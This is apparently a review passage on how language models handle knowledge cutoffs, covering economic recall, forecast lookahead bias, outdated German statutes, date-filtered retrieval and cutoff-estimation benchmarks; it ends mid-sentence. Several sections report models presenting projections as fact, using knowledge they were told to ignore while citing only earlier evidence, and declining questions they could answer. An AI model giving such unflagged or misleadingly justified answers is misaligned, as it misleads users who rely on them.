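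Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know the figures for seven quarters beyond the last one it could recall. Those quarters ended before the model's stated cutoff of December 2023, so its training data probably included some reports about them. The model seems to have learned that it should know about 2022 without retaining the figures. For a user, the result is the same as an unflagged projection, but the cause is poor recall of a period that the training data covered. A warning based on the stated cutoff would not have caught the problem.

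Recall errors of this kind can also impair a model's later reasoning. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) compares models' forecasts with market forecasts and finds that the two disagree most when the model confidently recalls nearby historical facts incorrectly, and less when it doesn't recall them at all.

The other three models scored between 32% and 34% on the facts they disclaimed, a little above the 27% expected from chance. They may have followed trends that the controls did not remove. GPT-4o may also have retained some information from the months between its measured and stated cutoffs. Most of their guesses were still wrong, so the disclaimers were useful. *MemTrial* (2026) found a similar drop for investment returns. Given only a date, models could recall returns from before their cutoffs but hardly any from afterwards.

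### Correct answers labelled as guesses

GPT-5 was also cautious about facts it could answer correctly. It answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. These percentages cover different sets of facts, so the difference between them is not an exact error rate. Among the controlled facts dated before its measured cutoff, which give a better measure, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of 46% but still answered 75% of the disclaimed ones correctly.

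Share prices account for much of this. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. For example, it said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct figure of $55.51, which suggests that it had memorized the price. In all four models, claims to know Fed decisions matched accuracy much more closely, possibly because news reports repeat a rate decision far more often than the price of one share on one day.

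Answers that GPT-5 marked as guesses were right three times in four for dates before the measured cutoff, but only one time in three for later dates. A reader who doesn't know the cutoff can't tell which rate applies. Smaller models make the opposite mistake. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B marked about 70% of the facts as known but answered only 36–37% of the controlled ones correctly.

The wording of a question can change whether a model claims to know the answer without changing the answer itself. When the prompt declared a date in the past, GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge but stayed just as accurate. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of claiming knowledge fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, also with almost no effect on accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 37% to 46%.

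When given a declared date, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers about the period before its measured cutoff as predictions. Those answers were 82% accurate, compared with 39% for its answers about later months. The label mostly reflected the user's request rather than the source of the answer. Instructions to ignore later events do not solve the problem either. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work in which models given such instructions still reproduced economic values from after the specified date.

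### Figures for quarters that had not happened

In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US figures on economic growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production, without giving it options to choose from. The questions covered quarters from the 1940s to early 2027, although the model's training data ended in April 2024 and it had no access to search.

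The model gave figures for the whole period. Those after its cutoff followed a fairly smooth path from the last known values and missed both the weak growth and the strong industrial production of early 2025. The model was clearly extrapolating, but the researchers had told it to estimate if it was unsure and to give a single number, because their early prompts often produced ranges or no answer.

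The model's written reasoning showed that it was forecasting, but a second model then extracted one number from each response, so the data left out any such explanation. Software that pulls a figure out of a longer answer can likewise show a user a projection without the model's statement that it is one.

A chart of Claude's answers would not show a visible break between remembered and projected values either. Its estimates of growth were too smooth even for decades that its training data covered, because it remembered booms and recessions better than individual quarters. Its accuracy had also begun to decline before the cutoff, with the typical error roughly doubling over the final year for most of the four series. Crane and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain less about recent months, since books and academic papers take years to appear.

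### Releases that had not yet come out

Crane and colleagues also tested the model's recall of when agencies had published their data. They asked it to suppose it was 5 p.m. on a particular day and to name the latest month for which a figure was available. They repeated the question ten times for each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, for each of 13 monthly indicators.

On 20.2% of days, the model cited unpublished data for at least one indicator in more than half of its answers. Inflation, the worst single indicator, had this problem on just under 7% of days. The overall rate was higher because the errors for different indicators fell on different days. If 13 indicators each failed independently on 1.7% of days, at least one would fail on about 20% of days. Asking a model to summarise the latest data on the whole economy is therefore much riskier than asking for one figure.

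Some of these errors came from assuming the usual schedule. The US government normally publishes its employment report on the first Friday of the month. The report for December 2014 came out late, on 9 January 2015, but the model confidently treated it as already available in the first days of January. As in the example of the AI Act's start date, the model projected the date from an agency's habits. However, this report came out a decade before the training cutoff, so the model failed to recall an exception rather than mispredicting an event after its cutoff.

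More often, the model made the opposite error and named an old release when a newer one was already out. In some answers it wrote that it was being conservative. Crane and colleagues then instructed it to name the new release whenever it was at least 51% sure that the release had come out. This made the answers about construction spending more accurate. For inflation, where the two errors had been about equally common, it nearly eliminated outdated answers but produced so many premature ones that overall accuracy fell. Such an instruction shifts a model between persistence and projection, so whether it helps depends on which error the model was making more often.

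### Extrapolating interest rates step by step

A model's written explanation can show how it arrives at a projected rate, but may omit some of what influenced it. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three models the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, using real figures from 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. For each set of figures, they collected 100 answers with the true date and 100 with a false date of February 2030. They told the models to ignore everything they knew from after a given date, except the figures in the prompt.

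If a model followed that instruction, the change of date should have made little difference to its forecasts. All three models failed the test. Their forecasts differed especially sharply around the financial crisis of 2007–2009. With figures from November 2008, when the lower end of the Fed's range was 1%, the published sample answers were:

| Model | Forecast for November 2009, with the true date | Forecast for February 2031, with the false date |
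|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The Fed cut the lower end of its target range for interest rates to zero in December 2008 and kept it there throughout 2009. The models usually interpreted the figures as the start of a recession when given the true date, but when given the false date, they predicted from the 3.7% inflation figure that the Fed would raise rates to bring inflation down. That reasoning fits how the Fed usually behaves, but it was wrong in 2008.

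A model answering a real post-cutoff question is in much the same position as the models given the false date. Its training data may show how the institution usually reacts, and a user may supply a few current figures, but the model lacks information about the events that would make this occasion different. Models do far better with up-to-date information. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) reports a six-month live test in which the best AI agents matched the consensus of professional forecasters.

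Kimi-K2's answers contain the clearest examples of extrapolation. Given figures from May 2021 and the false date of February 2030, the model confidently assumed "a standard quarterly-tightening cadence" of quarter-point rate rises starting in March 2030. It then miscounted, predicting eight rises by February 2031 and a rate of 2%. A quarterly pace would allow only four rises in that time, which would bring the rate to 1%.

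The Fed's actual pace after May 2021 was uneven. It left rates unchanged for the rest of that year, then raised them seven times in 2022: once by a quarter of a point, twice by half a point and four times by three quarters. In May 2022 the lower end of its target range stood at 0.75%. Kimi-K2 had forecast 0.25% when given the true date.

The researchers requested all of these answers as forecasts, and the models labelled them as forecasts. They show how a model constructs a projection, but none is a projection stated as fact. Eliseev and Seleznev also found that some forecasts shifted with the date even when both dates lay in the future, so a difference between two sets of answers does not always mean that a model used forbidden knowledge. Those shifts were mostly smaller than the ones between true and false dates.

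Some answers revealed such knowledge directly. Asked to forecast inflation from August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". DeepSeek-V3.1's answers rarely contained such references. Its explanation for November 2008 relied on the figures in the prompt, and would have looked sound to a reader who didn't know that the model had made the opposite forecast from the same figures when the prompt gave a false date.

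Kimi-K2's forecast from May 2005 is harder to interpret. The lower end of the range was 3%, and the model forecast 5% for May 2006, reasoning that "steady 25 bp moves at every meeting" (quarter-point rises) would add two points over eight meetings. The Fed did raise rates by a quarter of a point at each of the next eight meetings, reaching 5% on 10 May 2006. The prompt had forbidden the use of anything known after May 2002 apart from the supplied figures, and the model's explanation cites only earlier episodes. But its training data contained the outcome, so the forecast may be a successful extrapolation or a remembered result with reasoning added to support it.

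## German statutes amended after the cutoff

*Asking For An Old Friend*, published in May 2026 by Prior, Schultz and Grabmair of the Technical University of Munich, tests language models on German statutes that changed on known dates. Its questions describe a person's situation and give dates, but don't mention that the law has changed. The model has to write a full legal answer, so a reader can see which rule it applied.

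### Building questions from two versions of a provision

Germany has no official machine-readable archive of its statutes as they stood on past dates, so Prior and colleagues took old and new versions from a private website, buzer.de. They covered six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. They tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on amendments after 1 November 2024, a cutoff later than the end of both models' training data.

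The software randomly picked a provision with a version that took effect after the cutoff, and paired that version with the previous one. Gemini 3 Pro then classified the change as substantive if it altered something like a right, a duty, a deadline or an amount. If the change only tidied the wording, the software drew another provision. For substantive changes, Gemini wrote a short case with facts dated after the cutoff, and a reference answer that depended on the new version.

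Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked the results and kept 312 of 697 questions across the whole benchmark. Some of the rejected questions contained legal errors or depended on a trivial amendment. Others had the same answer under both versions of the statute, so the answer couldn't show which version a model had used. Of those kept, 115 concern amendments after the cutoff, and the other 197 concern older events, for which the model must apply a version that has since lapsed.

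### A tenant's email

In one of the 115 cases, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another home and objects by email on 20 February, citing hardship. The landlord replies that an objection is valid only as a letter signed by hand. The question for the model is whether the email met the formal requirements.

The answer depends on section 574b of the Civil Code, which used to require an objection in writing. In German law, that means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, according to the legal publisher Haufe, "text form" has been enough, which means a readable statement on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email qualifies, so the tenant is right. Under the old rule the landlord would have been right, and a tenant who relied on an outdated answer might give up a valid objection.

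The *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), an act to cut paperwork, changed "in writing" to "in text form" in the German text of section 574b. The Bundestag adopted the act on 26 September 2024, and the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), published it on 29 October, three days before the benchmark's cutoff. The change took effect after the cutoff, but a model that had learned about the act could have answered correctly by assuming that the change would take effect on schedule. The same assumption gives the wrong answer about the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, whose start date the EU moved.

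The act makes the same substitution in dozens of other provisions, and it amends four of the benchmark's six statutes. Several of the 115 questions may therefore depend on this one act, which would make the 115 weaker evidence than questions about 115 unrelated amendments. Prior and colleagues identified 39 of the 312 questions in the full set as duplicates, with different stories about the same amendment. They kept these questions to check whether models answered them consistently.

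### Correct outcomes without correct reasoning

In the test without retrieval, the prompt told each model to act as a German legal expert and to rely only on the legal texts provided. If the information was insufficient, the model was to reply with the sentence "The information provided is not sufficient to answer the question." The researchers provided no legal texts, so this would have been a proper reply to every question. GPT-5.1 never used it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

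Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it four scores between 0 and 1. The scores covered the outcome, the reasoning, the legal basis (whether the model found the right provisions) and the version of those provisions. This table shows how many of the 115 answers received full marks:

| Model, without retrieval | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version | Refusals |
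|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 0% | 3% | 14% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 22 |

Mean scores for reasoning and version are higher because they include partial credit. On those two measures, GPT-5.1 averaged about 0.2 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 0.1. The 0% for reasoning means no answer had a fully correct argument, although some were partly right.

An outcome score of 40% is weak, because many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as valid or invalid, and random guessing would get about half of those right. Applying the old law should produce an even lower score, because the reviewers tried to keep only questions on which the old and new versions lead to different results. A model that applied the old law and made no other mistake would get every such two-answer question wrong.

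Some of GPT-5.1's correct outcomes must therefore have come from other mistakes or from luck. It reached the right outcome in 46 cases but received full marks for applying the correct version of the law in only 16, so in at least 30 cases it was right without fully applying that version. In the tenancy case, for example, a model could conclude that the email was valid because an email counts as a signed letter. The outcome would be right, but the reason would be false under both versions of the law.

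The refusal count covers only one-line refusals, so it does not show how often models gave an answer and warned that the law might have changed. For the tenant, such an answer might read, "The version I know requires a signed letter, but your dates fall after my information ends, so check whether section 574b has changed." The four scores give no separate credit for this warning. Prior and colleagues report that the models usually applied the old provisions confidently, but their evidence that models rarely expressed uncertainty is the small number of refusals.

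### Retrieving the law in force on a given date

The remedy that Prior and colleagues tested is a form of retrieval that takes account of dates. It works as follows:

1. Software finds the date of the facts in the user's question. In the tenancy case this is February 2025.
2. The model identifies the statute that applies, here the Civil Code.
3. The software discards every version of the statute's provisions that was not in force on that date. The old section 574b lapsed at the end of 2024, so it drops out.
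4. The system searches the remaining provisions. In one variant, software converts the question and the provisions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and selects the six closest passages. In the other, the model chooses provisions from the statute's table of contents.
5. The model receives the full text of the selected provisions and writes its answer.

The researchers compared both variants with the models' ordinary web search tools. These are again the shares of answers with full marks:

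| Model and method | Outcome | Reasoning | Legal basis | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 3% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1, date filter and closest passages | 83% | 50% | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 19% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and closest passages | 87% | 51% | 50% | 70% |
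| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 50% | 48% | 71% |

Date-filtered retrieval roughly doubled GPT-5.1's correct outcomes, while web search barely improved them. Even with the right law supplied, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. Mean scores for date-filtered retrieval were between 0.78 and 0.88 on all four measures, so the reasoning in many of the other answers was only partly wrong.

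The comparison favours the date filter in two ways. Its database came from the same source as the questions, so it contained the relevant provisions, whereas a web search might return only commentary or an old copy. Web search was also optional, so a model could answer without using it.

The date filter is more useful for older events, when the current version of the law is the wrong one. For recent events, a database of current law only would often work just as well. In another of the benchmark's cases, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the rule that lets police do this in drink-driving cases only took effect on 24 August 2017. On the 113 older-law questions that depend on a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a fully correct outcome 35% of the time without retrieval, 64%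 with web search and about 80% with either date-filtered method.

Supplying legal texts also made Claude Opus 4.5 refuse less often and GPT-5.2 refuse more often. On the same 113 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 times without texts and at most once with date-filtered retrieval. GPT-5.2 refused once without texts and 11 or 15 times with them. GPT-5.2 may have treated the instruction as a request to check whether the supplied provisions were adequate, so that it had no effect when none were supplied. If so, the same instruction would give little protection in an ordinary chat, where the model answers from memory.

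*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) reports a larger benefit in French tax law. Its 209 questions ask for a figure, such as an allowance or a threshold, that applied on a given date. Eleven models answered an average of 3.0% correctly without retrieval, 2.7% with the current version of the right article, and 98.3% with versions matched to the date. The first two scores are low by design, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had already failed, and almost none whose answer appears in the current law. The 98.3% is more informative, since the system had to find both the article and its version. However, the task was easier than the German one because most questions named the article and the answer was a number that the model could copy.

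Cymbler and colleagues also object to using a language model as a judge, because it may make the same outdated error it is meant to detect. They instead checked the article number and figure in each answer automatically. The German study reduces this risk by giving the judge a reference answer, and a legal expert who rescored 192 answers largely agreed with the judge. Agreement was weaker for answers written without retrieval or with web search than for those written with date-filtered retrieval. The low scores without retrieval are therefore less exact than the high scores with date-filtered retrieval.

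Choosing the version in force on the date of the facts can still produce the wrong law. The 2024 act also relaxed the requirement for long commercial leases from written form to text form, as the German tenants' association explains (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025). But it kept the old rule for existing commercial leases for another year, unless the parties amended them. For a lease signed in 2023 and disputed in mid-2025, the filter would discard the version that applied. A case with several dates can cause a similar problem. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January, the software would have to use the date of the objection.

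### An assumption that the law stayed the same

The typical error in the German study is a persistence answer, in which the model applies the last version of the statute it knows instead of inventing an amendment. A few wrong answers may contain invented amendments, but the study doesn't count these separately.

Assuming that a law has not changed is usually right, because most provisions stay the same from one year to the next. The benchmark includes only provisions that changed, so its results do not show how often a model would mislead someone who asked an ordinary legal question. The harm from an outdated answer also varies. A tenant who follows the old section 574b could lose a home. The 2024 act also cut how long businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, but a firm that follows the old rule will only store some invoices for longer than necessary.

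The training cutoff may also explain less of the failure than the results suggest. Without retrieval, newer models did about as badly on the older-law questions about a single provision. GPT-5.2 got the outcome fully correct on 50% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35%. Those cases took place between 2005 and mid-2024, so the relevant law was old enough to appear in training data. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ from those in the post-cutoff test, but it suggests that GPT-5.1 might have failed many of the 115 questions even with a later cutoff, because models recall the details of German statutes poorly. A better test would give one model similar questions about amendments from the months just before and after its cutoff.

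Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, came closer to this by using the same task for versions of the law from different years. They asked models to recite Chinese criminal and procedural provisions as they stood under 13 sets of amendments between 2000 and 2025. The models were most accurate on versions from 2021 and 2022, which the researchers place near the models' training cutoffs, and less accurate on older and newer ones. A cutoff would explain only the drop for newer versions.

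Models can also apply an old rule when the amendment falls well within their training data. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel gave three assistants 60 cases in Indian contract law in early 2026. Ten tested recent law, mainly a 2018 amendment that made it much harder for courts to refuse to order a party to perform a contract. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven of the ten right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. All three did better on the basic rules of contract formation. The researchers suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the newer statute.

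The assistants also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 in 19 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT in four. The prompt may have raised these ratings, because it told the assistants to give a definitive verdict as a senior judge. Ten cases are also too few for a reliable ranking. But the results show that a warning limited to events after the cutoff would not cover some outdated legal answers.

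### Missing and invented amendments in Chinese law

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on invented amendments, although it tested memory of past law, not post-cutoff questions. In one task, models receive the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and must name the version in force on that date. For the Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998, the correct answer is the title alone, which stands for the original version, and adding "(2009 Amendment)" makes the answer wrong.

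The best result on the 452 questions in this task was 61%. In most errors the model gave the right title with the wrong version label. For two models, the researchers sorted these label errors by type:

| Model | Missing label | Label added to an original version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 30% | 19% |
| LegalOne-8B | 1% | 53% |
| LegalOne-8B, with extended reasoning | 50% | 18% |

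The remaining errors include wrong years and wrong amendment numbers. Omitting an amendment label resembles a persistence answer, because it treats an amended statute as if it were still in its original form. Adding a label to an unamended statute is closer to projecting a new development, though the model may not have invented the amendment. The Arbitration Law was amended in 2009, and the model's mistake would be to apply that amendment eleven years too early.

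GPT-5.4 tended to omit amendments, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal texts, tended to add false ones. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, shifted GPT-5.4 towards adding false amendments and LegalOne-8B towards omitting real ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed, from 60% to 59%. Extended reasoning therefore does not reliably correct either error, and a model that mostly gives outdated answers under one setting may add more false amendments under another. It remains untested whether the same shift occurs for law after a model's cutoff.

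### Gaps in the record of amendments

Date-filtered retrieval depends on a complete record of changes. If the German database had lacked the amendment to section 574b, the filter would have treated the old text as valid in February 2025, and the model would have had a document to support its wrong answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a related problem with technical standards for the internet. The models in that test reviewed answers supposedly written by someone else, so it concerns the use of documents, not memory or training cutoffs.

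The researchers took 48 cases in which a new standard had replaced an old one, and wrote answers that wrongly cited the old one. The reviewing model saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, without any sentence that stated the replacement. It could also see an entry from a record of replacements. With a correct record, all four models caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so that the record listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The models caught this many of those 24 errors:

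| Model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | The same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models followed the record over evidence that they could otherwise use. The result was much the same when the entry read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. They took the lack of a recorded change as evidence that nothing had changed, which is also the assumption behind a persistence answer.

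Real records of amendments often have such gaps, and language models can't yet be relied on to fill them. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had to merge amendments into the text of a statute. The models' output matched the correct text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

Warning the models about gaps in the record restored most of the lost detections for three of the four, but it also brought back false alarms. Of 48 older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported none as outdated with the incomplete record alone and eight with the warning added. A legal assistant with a similar warning might catch more superseded provisions, but it would also tell some users that a valid rule had lapsed.

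## Whether models know their own cutoff

A model could avoid presenting a projection as fact by identifying its training cutoff and comparing it with the date in the question, or by detecting that it has no information about the event. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with questions about the news. Their tests usually record whether a model answered or declined, but not what its wrong answers contained, so they provide little direct evidence about invented institutional developments.

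### Finding the version a model predicts best

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues estimated where models' knowledge ended without asking them any questions. They used *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Software splits the text into short fragments called tokens, and at each step the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

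A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, and 20 if it gives every token one in twenty. A model trained on many copies of a country's 2019 Wikipedia article will give a high probability to the name of the 2019 president, so its perplexity will be lower on that version than on the 2023 one.

The researchers turned this into a dating method:

1. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023.
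2. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

The low point isn't always sharp, so they advise reading the result as a spread of dates. They tested models with public or well-described training data, which let them compare the estimates with the documents themselves:

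| Model | Wikipedia copy that the developers included | Versions it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020, repeated three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None | Around January 2020 |

RedPajama's result has two causes. Its developers used several collections from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web. A collection from 2023 can also include versions of a Wikipedia article going back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were from before 2023.

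The other cause is failed deduplication. Developers run software to remove repeated documents, but it often misses near-copies. One widely used dataset kept two documents that differed only in spacing. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other sites remained. Old versions of Wikipedia articles therefore appeared many times in the training data, while the official recent copy usually appeared once. Pythia did not have this problem because its developers deliberately repeated the recent copy. When they trained another version of Pythia without those repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier.

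Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they tested several models on *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication. Perplexity began to rise in early 2020, about when those models' training data ended. News articles seldom change after publication, so the training data rarely includes older versions of them. Statutes are more like Wikipedia articles, because old copies stay online after each amendment. A model may therefore have been trained on news reports about a new law and still reproduce the old text, in which case no single cutoff date would describe its knowledge of both news and statutes.

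This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which developers of commercial assistants often withhold. It also measures familiarity with a text, which does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Testing models on unpredictable news

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues from November 2025, needs only a model's answers. To produce its 1,713 questions, the researchers sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped them by story, and had DeepSeek-V3 draft questions from selected stories. They then picked the unpredictable questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. A typical question, which they published but left out of the final set, is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

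The prompt allows the reply "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 then scores each answer against a reference answer, giving 2 points for including all the main ideas, 1 for some and 0 for none. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores closely matched those of two human judges.

To find the cutoff, the researchers put the scores in date order and used *changepoint detection*, which looks for dates where the average shifts abruptly. The software divides the scores into segments and measures how far each score lies from its segment's average. Adding segments never worsens the fit, so the software adds a penalty for every division and chooses the arrangement with the lowest total of distances and penalties.

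Suppose a model's scores on eight questions, in date order, are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. The overall average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 6. Dividing the scores in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances then add up to 1.5. With a penalty of 2 for each division, the total still falls from 6 to 3.5, so the division is worthwhile. A second division would reduce the sum by at most 0.25, which is less than the penalty. The software would therefore report one changepoint, between the fourth and fifth questions, even though the model got one question partly wrong before it and one partly right after it.

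### Stated, self-reported and measured dates

Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff and looked up the date its developer had published. This table gives the results for seven models, with the share of questions that each declined to answer after its last changepoint:

| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
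| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 77% |
| Grok-3 | October 2023 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | June 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
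| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | August 2024 | January 2024 | 13% |

The stated date for GPT-OSS-120B comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and differs from the July 2024 date that Pęzik and colleagues list. Their paper gives two self-reported dates for Grok-4, November 2023 in the text and October 2023 in the results table. Neither discrepancy matters much next to gaps of a year or more.

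Self-reported cutoff dates are usually too early. Of the 34 models with a measured cutoff, 20 had a self-reported date at least two months before their last changepoint, and eight had one at least two months after it.

A model has little basis for a good answer about its own cutoff, because its pretraining text was written before the model existed and can't include that information. The text does include many statements about older models. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 matches the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model that people discussed widely online, so it may have repeated statements about that model. Pęzik and colleagues suggest two other explanations: OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious about its knowledge, or it may be poor at judging its own training data.

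Developers can teach a model its cutoff date during post-training or supply it in a system prompt. All four Llama models in the study gave the exact date that their developer, Meta, had published, but their scores had dropped three to nine months before that date. The models were probably repeating a date they had learned. Such an answer tells a user which date Meta published, but it doesn't show where the model's knowledge ends.

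How accurately a model states its cutoff doesn't reliably predict whether it will guess about later events. Gemma 3 4B named a date two months before its measured cutoff but declined only 13% of questions about later events. Claude Sonnet 4 named a date eight months too early but declined 95%. GPT-OSS-120B gave 2021 as its cutoff, yet attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after September 2023. Even a model that gave the right cutoff would need today's date to judge how out of date its information was.

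### When several models share a changepoint

Many models had more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it on a large collection ending in early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer material.

The rest of their results cast doubt on that explanation. Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a changepoint in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training in the same month. Questions about events after that date may be harder, or web collections that many developers share may cover those events less well. In either case, the strongest models' scores would change little. In the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, Gemini 3 Pro averaged at least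 1.6 in every month of 2023.

The same doubt applies to GPT-OSS-120B. Its changepoint falls on 3 September 2023, the same date as a changepoint for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its leaderboard scores also decline gradually, averaging 0.79 for events in 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025, so September 2023 is a rough marker within a long decline.

GPT-OSS-120B refused 32% of questions about events after September 2023, but OpenAI trained it on data up to June 2024. Some of the questions it attempted were about events in its training data, and it got some of them right. Its refusal rate on questions about events after June 2024 could be higher or lower than 32%.

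### Refusing too little and too much

A high refusal rate after the cutoff is useful only if the model answers questions from before it. Comparing the two periods shows how well a model separates them:

| Model | Declined before the first changepoint | Declined after the last |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13% |

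Claude Sonnet 4 made few guesses about later events, but it also declined more than a quarter of the questions from its best period and 47% of those from its middle period. Grok-4 was more willing to answer questions about events it knew, but it also attempted nearly a quarter of those from after its cutoff. A developer has to decide which mistake does more harm. A user who asks about a court deadline can look it up after an unnecessary "I don't know", but could lose the case by relying on a confident wrong date.

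Larger models may also be better at detecting gaps in their knowledge. Gemma 3 27B declined 46% of questions after its last changepoint, compared with 13% for the 4B version. The two figures cover different periods because the larger model's knowledge ended about four months later, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in refusals.

A model that names the wrong victim of the New York hotel shooting has made up a detail. It can't be repeating an answer that used to be correct, because there was no earlier victim to name. But the question already states that the shooting happened, so this is a weaker error than making up a whole event. Very few of the published examples concern a regulator or court.

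Other questions allow a persistence answer. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died. The correct answer is 21 March 2025, but a model with an earlier cutoff might reply that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025". They warn that DeepSeek-V3 may give such an answer a high score because it sounds reasonable. The benchmark would then sometimes count a persistence answer as knowledge, but they found such errors too rare to hide the drop at the cutoff.

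### Knowledge behind a refusal

A model sometimes declines to answer, or denies that an event took place, even though it can produce the right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test in which GPT-4o was asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. The researchers then added a system prompt giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023, a month later than its stated cutoff. When asked again, GPT-4o correctly answered that the two leaders had met on 15 November 2023 at a summit in San Francisco.

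One explanation is that GPT-4o's training data included some news from November, but the model had learned not to discuss anything after October. A measured cutoff would then partly reflect a model's refusals, which is why Pęzik and colleagues track them alongside scores.

The other explanation is trajectory extrapolation. News reports in October had already discussed a possible visit by Xi in November, so GPT-4o could have guessed the most likely date. The wording of its answer fits this explanation, because it first refers to "a planned meeting" and then says that the leaders met. A model that answered the employer's question about the AI Act would likewise treat a plan as a completed event. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, the new system prompt contained no information about the meeting, yet it changed GPT-4o's answer from a denial to a confident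 report. Telling a model that its cutoff is later than it is could therefore produce more unflagged projections.

### A Mistral model before and after further training

Further training can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Pęzik and colleagues compared Mistral Small 3.2 with a version that the developers of the PLLuM model family had pretrained further on more text. The original Mistral model declined nearly every question about events in 2025 and answered the other 15 incorrectly.

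The PLLuM version answered far more freely. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it scored as follows:

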